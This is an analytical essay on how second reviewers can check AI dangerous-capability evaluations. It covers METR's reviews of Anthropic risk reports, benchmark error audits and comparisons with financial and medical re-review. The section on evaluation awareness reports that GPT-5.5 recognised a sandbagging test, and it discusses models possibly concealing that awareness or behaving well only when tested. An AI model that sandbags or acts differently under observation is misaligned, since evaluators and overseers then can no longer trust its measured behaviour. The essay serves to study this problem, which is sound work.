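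AISI and its collaborator Irregular, a security lab, suggest choosing a token budget by plotting the cost per success against the budget. With a very small budget, successes are so rare that each one is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible if the reviewer is worried about an attacker who wants value for money. A government-backed attacker might be willing to pay more, so a reviewer worried about one should look at larger budgets.

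The second team should also copy, or deliberately change, the feedback the model receives. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. The extra attempts added about 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and about 9 when it didn't. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, so a hacking test without feedback may understate the danger. A novice following a biological protocol may not know for days whether it has worked, so instant feedback would make that test too easy.

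For expert red teaming, the second expert could work in two stages. In the first, she gets the scenario and the budget but not the auditor's prompts, which tests whether the result depended on one person's skill. In the second, she reads the auditor's session and tries to improve on it. If she gets a dangerous answer at either stage, the model has the capability. If she doesn't, two experts have failed instead of one, which is better evidence that the model lacks the capability but is still limited by the time they spent.

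Different tests by different teams can support a broad conclusion without confirming any particular score. Irregular, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation all tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills before its release. Irregular found that it solved 7 of 11 long scenarios, while GPT-5.4 solved 5. The US center found that it beat earlier GPT models on automated tests, but the center's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in manual testing. All three teams thought the model had improved, so a reviewer can be fairly confident that it did, though the size of the improvement seems to depend on the method.

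### When the model may recognise the test

A repeated test can reproduce the original result and still be misleading if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5, the model had a reason to score below 50% but still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. However, 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model knew it was being tested, compared with 0% of the comparison samples, where it had no reason to fail. In some samples it used the words "sandbagging/deception eval".

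A reviewer should separate the finding that the model could answer the questions from the finding that it does not sandbag. The correct answers prove the first, whatever the model believed about the test. The second is much weaker, because a model that recognises a sandbagging test may behave well only on that test.

The comparison samples make Apollo's result more useful because they let readers tell whether GPT-5.5 wrote about evaluations all the time or only when given a reason to fail. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which AISI criticised many tests of scheming (covert misbehaviour by a model) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions.

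Awareness rates also need checking. The same system card reports awareness in 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples overall. Forkast, a trade news site, later reported 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not all measure the same thing, so a reviewer should ask which tests and checkpoint each one covers. The labels also depend on judgement, and OpenAI found that some models reasoned so elaborately about the test that its researchers struggled to decide whether a model believed it was in an alignment evaluation. Two readers should therefore label a sample of the traces independently, as they would with disputed scores.

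A falling rate does not necessarily mean that models are less aware of being tested. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness, and reading a model's reasoning reveals only the awareness it puts into words. METR observed substantial awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the lower figure. A second team could rerun the test with more realistic files and a more believable user to see whether the behaviour changes. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, outside evaluators lack the time and access this requires.

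An evaluator may also decide it has no finding to report. In a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, Ivanov writes that Apollo cited the model's strong awareness as a reason Apollo could not properly assess its alignment. A reviewer should respect such an answer and make sure nobody later describes it as a pass.

### Trials with human participants

Human trials are the most expensive live evidence to repeat, but other people can reanalyse the data from a well-run trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless versions of the steps needed to build a virus. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet and AI models or the internet alone.

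The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The trial could not support an auditor's summary of this result as "no uplift". The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and so few people succeeded that two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead.

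Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success, had no effect, or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the data.

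A reviewer can check much of this because the plan and the analysis code are public. The paper's data statement does not list individual participants' results as available, so the reviewer would have to request them. With those results, the reviewer could test the effect of two late changes. After the trial had ended, the researchers cut the amount of virus needed for success in one task to a fifth of the original figure. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. Making these changes after learning who was in which group would have been a serious problem, but the researchers made both before then, so they could not have known which group would benefit.

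The chat logs may be even more valuable, because a reviewer could use them to estimate how many failures came from bad answers, which newer models might fix, and how many came from people using the models poorly. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences for one task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

Repeating the trial would be harder. The participants attended for roughly 22,000 hours in total, and a new trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. It would also test different models, since the original models are now more than a year old and two new ones arrived during the trial. An auditor who cites the original trial as evidence about a current model needs a separate argument that the result still applies. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

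The reviewer should ask about the funding too. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. According to the paper, funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial. The reviewer could ask the board whether it requested any changes to the text.

### Watching what nobody can repeat

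If a trial is too expensive to repeat, a reviewer appointed before it starts can observe part of it. The best steps to observe are those where a mistake would leave no record. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two coordinators who knew the group assignments carried samples to staff who did not. A careless remark at that handover could have revealed which group a sample came from, and nobody reading the data later could have detected it.

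An observer of red teaming should choose the session and give little notice, because people take more care when they expect a visitor. The observer should write notes before discussing the session with the testers, and should not suggest prompts, because doing so would make the observer part of the test. A reviewer who arrives after the work is done can ask for a demonstration. The demonstration shows how well the staff can run the test, but it is weak evidence of how they ran it the first time.

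### Reviewing interviews

Published guidance on AI evaluation contains little about interviews. OpenAI's playbook mentions them only in its glossary, as one thing an assessment may be based on. But auditors rely on them, as METR did at Anthropic, so the reviewer needs some way to check them.

Good interview notes preserve the questions, the substance of the answers, the names of those present, and any documents the interviewee mentioned. They usually lose tone, questions the interviewer thought of but didn't ask, and exact wording, which matters when an engineer said "we tested most of it" and the interviewer wrote "tests completed". A sound recording fixes much of this, but may make employees more guarded. A reasonable alternative is for two people to take notes separately and for the interviewee to correct the result within a few days. The auditor should keep the uncorrected version in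 case the employer's lawyers made the corrections.

The reviewer should first mark each statement in the notes as something the person saw, something the person heard from others, or the auditor's own inference. The reviewer should then look for documents, which often settle a point better than a second interview. Sincere people can misjudge their own experience. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, although their group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

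A second interview is worthwhile when an important finding rests on one person's account that no document can confirm, when the notes are ambiguous or contradict other evidence, when the auditor missed an obvious question, or when a manager sat in on the first interview. The most useful people to interview again are often the person who ran the test and anyone who disagreed with the conclusion, including former employees.

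By the second conversation, the person may have read the report, talked to colleagues, or forgotten details. The reviewer should therefore ask the person to describe what happened in their own words, and only then show them the auditor's notes and ask about differences. If an answer has changed, the first one may have been false, but the auditor may also have misheard it, or the person may have checked the facts since.

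A reviewer who has heard the same person as the auditor has little reason to defer to the auditor's impression, unlike an appeal judge who has only a transcript. However, the auditor may have heard a franker answer, given before anyone knew it would matter. If the two impressions conflict and no document shows which is right, the reviewer should report both accounts and treat the point as unproven.

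## What reviews on paper and reviews with inside access have found

Interviews and internal data take far more effort to arrange than an exchange of documents. The nearest thing to a test of whether they lead to different findings is METR's work on Anthropic. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports at least five times since October 2025. Two of those reviews, in May and November 2026, concerned the danger that AI systems could automate research and development, especially on AI itself, and so suddenly produce dangerous capabilities. METR had documents and written answers for the May review, and by the November review it had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff.

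### The May review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very low. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so could not automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as biology. The model scored near the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

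METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on a non-public supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR also had access to written answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. Although it was done on paper, the review took nine weeks, from 6 March to publication on 8 May.

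METR graded Anthropic's main claims on three dimensions. For "adequacy of information," it assessed whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. For "analytical rigor," it assessed whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is realistic about the strength of its case. For "agreement," METR reported whether it believes the claim, using evidence from any source.

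| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
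| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its risk reports must cover more | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR agreed with the first and third claims but was uncertain about the second, which connects them, so it accepted Anthropic's conclusion without accepting the argument for it.

METR also graded each of its objections as minor, significant or critical, and it graded none as critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the key conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion.

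The finding of "no critical issues" is less reassuring than it sounds, because under these definitions the grade depends on what else the reviewer knows. A reviewer who already believes the conclusion for other reasons will rarely find a flaw that changes their mind. METR acknowledged that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and, if the answers had not satisfied it, called some issues critical. A customer can therefore conclude from the grade that METR believed the conclusion, but not that the argument was sound. A second reviewer with less outside evidence should grade the same objections again.

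### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would both have chosen it, so the risk could have been large even if everyone had given that answer. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

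Five of the 16 employees initially chose an option above the lowest. Anthropic messaged those five privately and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to Anthropic, the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

This may well be true, but Anthropic followed up only on the answers that suggested danger. If some employees had misread the question in a way that overstated the model's abilities and others in a way that understated them, correcting only the first group would make the model look weaker than the staff thought it was. METR added that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

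One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR called this a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording, but it recommends that readers use the original. One answer in 16 makes little difference to the result, but a reader of the public report could not have found the mistake. METR found it through correspondence alone.

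The survey's wording may also have led people to give low answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, one of Anthropic's safety levels, and its opening line said the results would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The label on the most important table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR classed the wording, the small sample and the private follow-ups as minor issues. It was more worried about the coarse answer scale and about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work. Its earlier experiments with software developers had given it reason to doubt that they can. Classing the follow-ups as minor seems too lenient, because they reduced the number of inconvenient answers in Anthropic's summary from five to none, and METR had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but interviewing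 the five respondents would have been a much better way to find out.

The most far-sighted criticism required no inside information. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction, and that this could speed up progress enormously. By the autumn, METR and Anthropic were arguing mostly about speed.

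### Where METR's agreement came from

METR agreed that the risk was very low because it had measured Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's descriptions of mistakes the model made and some index scores it shared also helped, but METR did not consider them enough.

The reviewer decides in the final decision whether a right conclusion should stand when the reasons for it are poor. But the source of METR's confidence limits what other reviewers can learn from this case. A reviewer working in February, when Anthropic released the model, could not have looked back on months of public use. A reviewer without a testing programme would have had no measurements either, and given the same documents should probably have reported that Anthropic had not proved its case.

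METR has regularly drawn on live tests in its reviews on paper. For its March 2026 review of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR used its own estimate of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations.

When a company doesn't release a model to the public, there is also no evidence from public use, so a reviewer can learn about real use only from inside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release.

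### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers METR's work at the company between 12 August and 29 October. METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow progress.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of the company's algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand that excluded particularly sensitive matters. Two of Anthropic's own specialists in measuring acceleration met METR often to discuss the data. In May METR had recommended algorithmic efficiency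 as a better indicator than a staff survey, and now it could look at the figures.

Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one index, the AECI, its version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. The main result is METR's estimate, quoted by thezvi, that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By that estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

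Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A summary by thezvi calls this wider range a confidence interval, but METR did not calculate it from the index scores. The range seems to reflect doubts that no calculation on the index can capture, such as whether the index measures the right things.

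One of those doubts concerns the baseline. In the German translation on uncutnews.ch, METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used, the speedup would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also noted that the index favours tasks with checkable answers, which could exaggerate progress. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated changes in real-world impact.

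The 1.9 also doesn't isolate AI's contribution, so the index alone can't show whether AI has doubled the speed of research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It thought that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If AI was responsible for two-thirds of the extra 0.9, for example, it added 0.6 times the old pace and other causes added 0.3.

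### What employees said about their own productivity

Staff gave much larger figures for AI's help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

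People may be exaggerating, but a large gain on some tasks can also produce a modest gain overall. In July METR (2026) worked through an example without any internal data. It supposed that researchers had spent half their time writing code before AI, and that AI multiplied the amount of code they produced by 8. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use to combine inputs, each input counts in proportion to its share. With a share β of 50% and a multiplier *M* of 8, overall productivity rises by a factor of

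*M*<sup>β</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8.

If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, a related formula gives an estimate of 2.3 to 2.7. Both estimates leave out any help with tasks other than coding, so the true gain could be higher. It could also be lower, because the new code may be wordier and achieve less per line. METR wrote that internal data from Anthropic could settle at least part of this uncertainty. In the autumn, METR received counts of lines of code and pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) for all of Anthropic and for some research teams.

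The speed of progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as researchers' productivity, so even an accurate productivity figure would not be enough to determine it. METR had expected diminishing returns and the need for compute to prevent a marked acceleration unless other inputs grew substantially.

Controlled experiments also have this problem. In February METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers in its productivity study had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study was missing the tasks where AI helped most, so METR considered its result a likely lower bound. A reviewer with both self-reports and such an experiment can reasonably suspect that the truth lies between them, though the gap may be very wide.

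### The early-warning threshold

On the day it published the assessment, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report, from August, covered the period to 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of that date were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

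The disagreement was largely about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

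Both descriptions of 1.97 are correct, but a reader of the public one would not have guessed how close the estimate was to 2. METR's finding that a crossing was plausible also resembles what Anthropic had written privately. Much of what METR learned here through its access was that Anthropic itself had doubts, and METR could have learned that from one document without interviewing anyone.

An early-warning threshold is useful only if it prompts action before the danger is certain, so a plausible crossing should count for a lot. Developers may object that the threshold would then trigger constantly, since almost any uncertain result could plausibly cross it. That objection is weak when the company's own central estimate is just under the threshold, though it would be stronger if the estimate had been 1.3 with a small chance of 2.

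Some people at METR went further, including Ajeya Cotra, who was not on the review team but had read its report and Anthropic's policy. thezvi quotes her as thinking that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. She was writing in November about progress up to October, whereas the review covered the models of mid-July, so the two statements are compatible. The difference in dates also limits the reassuring half of METR's verdict, because Anthropic had finished training two newer models by the time METR published it. The Indian Express identifies them by the code names Model 3 and Model 4.

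Anthropic did not dispute the main findings. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He said nothing specific about the threshold, but promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

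Anthropic's agreement is useful evidence, but the company had mixed incentives. A crossed threshold is awkward for a developer that has called for the industry to slow down. However, Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

### Reviews from documents alone

METR reviewed a different section of the August report in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk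 was low. Anthropic had just raised its own rating of this risk from very low to low.

In the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe misalignment it does not know about, affecting a model's behaviour in all settings, is very unlikely. It supports this with four narrower claims, each worded as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A reviewer working from the report can check whether these four moderately strong arguments add up to a very strong one. That depends on how much they rest on the same evidence. If all four relied on the same tests, together they would give little more support than one alone.

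Other parts of the argument depend on facts outside the document. Anthropic also claims that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment it knows about, and it describes at length how it monitors internal use. A reviewer who only reads that description cannot tell whether the monitoring works. METR had tested this kind of system separately. Its list of research includes a March 2026 red-teaming exercise on Anthropic's internal agent monitoring.

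A review on paper can also improve a report before the public sees the final version. In March 2026, for example, METR published two versions of its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one on Anthropic's text of 11 February and one on a revised text it received on 3 March. In the first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places. Keeping both versions lets a later reviewer see what the developer changed after the criticism. If METR had published only the updated May review, readers would have thought that Anthropic had presented its survey evidence without a significant fault.

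METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss examined a method rather than a finished argument about risk. Reviewers can do much of this work from documents, because a careful reader can notice what a written method leaves out, just as METR noticed that Anthropic's argument left out partial automation. Interviews may still help where the method leaves a decision to staff judgement.

### How much of the difference access explains

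McCandlish concluded from the autumn assessment that reviewers can form a clearer picture when they have more access. This is probably right, but the reviews do not prove it, because almost everything else changed along with the level of access.

| | May 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Automated research | Misalignment | Automated research |
| Models | Opus 4.6 and weaker | Models of mid-July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Models of mid-July |
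| Material | Report, supplement, written answers | Internal version of the report | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rating of the risk | Very low | Low | Low |
| METR's view of that rating | Agreed, because of outside evidence | Agreed, but questioned the methodology | Agreed, but thought a threshold had plausibly been crossed |

The models in the November review were newer and stronger, so a review on paper might also have found them closer to a threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research before the August report, so METR was not testing the same claim twice. The acceleration that METR measured had begun only in October 2025, so there was a year of it to measure by the autumn of 2026, compared with about five months in March.

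The October review is a poor control, even though METR reviewed the same August report without the internal data. Whether a model has hidden goals is a different problem from how fast a company's research is going, and the reviewers spent less effort on it. They accepted the risk rating, but we can infer little from that about what they would have found with eleven weeks inside the company.

Comparisons within the autumn assessment are more informative because the models and the date stay the same. According to thezvi, Anthropic had already published a speedup estimate of about 1.7, and adding the recent internal models raised it to 1.9. The change is small, and 1.7 is well inside METR's interval, so Anthropic's published documents were enough for a rough figure.

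The internal models made more difference to the explanation. The unreleased models' scores do not fit the view that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew at the usual rate. With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could argue for that view. A single jump and a lasting acceleration lead to very different forecasts, so access was very useful here, though because of the scores and not the interviews.

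Seeing the internal evidence also seems to have changed minds at METR. Its staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, but afterwards most of those on the project thought that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. They still disagreed among themselves, and newer public models may also have influenced them.

METR's search for bottlenecks gives the best reason to want deep access. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. If METR had stopped after the first batch of data, it might have reported something different. So a reviewer with a little inside access may be no more accurate than one with none, and could easily be more confident.

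Deeper access can also make a finding harder for others to check. Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review, so a reader can follow each objection to the survey and disagree with its grade. The heavy redactions in November prevent this for much of the assessment, so a second reviewer would have to defer to METR much more on the November finding than on the May one, even though the November finding was better informed.

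Auditors could isolate the effect of access with little extra work. They would write down their provisional findings, and how confident they were in them, before opening the internal data, after each new batch, and after the interviews. The developer need not publish these notes, but a second reviewer could read them to see which evidence changed which finding. Early guesses that turn out wrong are the most useful part of such a record because they show where a review on paper would have gone wrong, though an auditor may worry about looking foolish for having made them.

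## How often a second look changes the result

How closely a reviewer should check an audit depends partly on how often auditors are wrong. Nobody can calculate that rate for dangerous-capability audits, because so few have had a second review. Rechecked AI benchmarks and official inspections of financial audits provide rough substitutes, and cancer trials in which a second doctor rereads the scans are a useful comparison. Published error rates range from a few percent to two-thirds, and much of that spread depends on which cases reviewers chose and what they counted as an error.

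### Coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark to filter out the unfair ones.

Many unfair problems got through anyway. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In most of these, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so correct solutions failed.

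OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, which is where tests that reject correct answers will turn up, so 59.4% should not be quoted as the benchmark's error rate. The figure comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, and the true rate could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. Selecting problems this way was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong answers.

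Those 82 problems, 16.4% of the benchmark, were enough to change the conclusion. If no model could fairly solve them, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so their remaining failures were weak evidence of any real limit. Contamination, on the other hand, inflated scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case apparently by using release notes from its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

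OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the whole set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on roughly 30%. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

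A reviewer who knows only that 30% of the tasks are broken can't tell whether a model's score is too high or too low. The best model had passed 587 of Pro's tasks, or 80.3%. Removing the 200 broken tasks leaves only 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some tests were loose enough that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

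### Mathematics problems and time horizons

The error rate found in Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems rose about eightfold between two checks. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which implies that there were 350 in total.

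The 2024 reviewers sampled at random, so they avoided the selection problem in the SWE-bench audits. But they could count only the errors they noticed. If the true rate was 42% all along, they caught about one error in eight. They may have caught a larger share, since the set has changed and the later review may have counted smaller faults. The hardest tier, which Epoch added later, does not explain the gap, because its error rate was 38%, slightly below the rest.

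The correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts. The old scores were therefore still mostly reliable for comparing models, but they were too low for judging whether a model had reached a fixed score.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had affected its results for every AI system it had measured. METR fits a curve that relates a system's success rate to the length of the task, and a penalty term in the calculation had made the curves too flat. Fixing this cut recent systems' time horizons at a 50% success rate by up to 20%, and changed those of earlier systems less (METR, 2026).

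METR then tried other reasonable choices. Different curves changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5, and leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it dropped more steeply on long tasks.

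Most of the alternatives lowered the recent estimates, but METR found that the results generally stayed within its very wide confidence intervals. A reader who had relied on the interval would have had little to revise, unlike one who had quoted the single figure.

| Re-examined | By whom | Cases chosen | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which built it | Problems a strong model often failed | 59.4% of 138 flawed, at least 16.4% of all 500 | The conclusion; OpenAI abandoned the benchmark |
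| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, which had recommended it | Tasks an automated filter flagged | 27.4% or 34.1% of all 731 broken | The conclusion; OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, which built it | The whole set | Errors in 42% | Scores rose; rankings mostly held |
| Time horizons | METR, which calculated them | Every system measured | Recent estimates fell by up to 20% | The number |

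### Inspections of financial audits

Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) re-examine parts of finished audits, which is the closest official equivalent of a second review. In 2025 they examined parts of 780 audits and found serious deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% in 2024, according to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The PCAOB had earlier reported a rate of 46% for 2023.

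A deficiency of this kind means that the audit firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence" for its opinion, according to a definition quoted in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The PCAOB's report on the accounting firm Deloitte (2026) cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the audited company's accounts are materially misstated. The equivalent in AI is a reviewer's conclusion that the auditor has not shown a model to be below the threshold, though the model may still be below it.

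Thomson Reuters notes that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and only some at random, so 23% probably overstates how common deficiencies are among all audits. But inspectors read only parts of each file and may miss deficiencies in the rest.

The rate also differs widely between auditors. In 2025 it was 8% for the four biggest American firms and 58% for foreign firms outside the global networks. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that it was 66% in the brokerage audits the same inspectors selected. AI evaluators are young organisations, so a reviewer has no good reason to assume they perform like the biggest accounting firms.

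The biggest firms' rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year, but it is unclear whether their audits improved that much. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that the inspectors became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can also challenge a draft finding before the board, then ask the SEC to review it under the arbitrary and capricious standard. The post describes this explanation as speculative because the whole process is confidential.

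Canada's audit regulator found significant problems in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025, compared with 24% in 2024 and 34% in 2023 (CPAB, 2026). Its rate therefore barely moved in the year the American rate fell most. But the comparison is inconclusive because CPAB inspected only 120 files, from a different mix of firms. The PCAOB's chairman said publicly in October that his staff were still looking for the causes of the American improvement.

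A deficiency rate depends on the inspector as well as the auditors. Published rates also omit any finding that a firm persuaded the board to drop. If AI regulators publish similar figures, they should include the number of draft findings they withdrew after an auditor objected.

### Rereading cancer scans

In many cancer trials, the treating doctor decides from scans whether a patient's tumour has grown. Some trials add a blinded central review, in which specialists who have never met the patient and do not know which treatment was given read the same scans. They are in much the same position as a reviewer who rereads transcripts of a test someone else ran.

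Central readers can disagree with the treating doctors about many patients without changing the trial's estimate of how well the drug works. Suppose a trial has 200 patients on a new drug and 200 on the old one. The treating doctors report tumour growth in 60 patients on the new drug and 100 on the old. The central readers reverse 80 of the 400 readings, but in each group 20 change from growth to no growth and 20 change the other way. The totals remain 60 and 100, so the estimated benefit of the new drug is the same.

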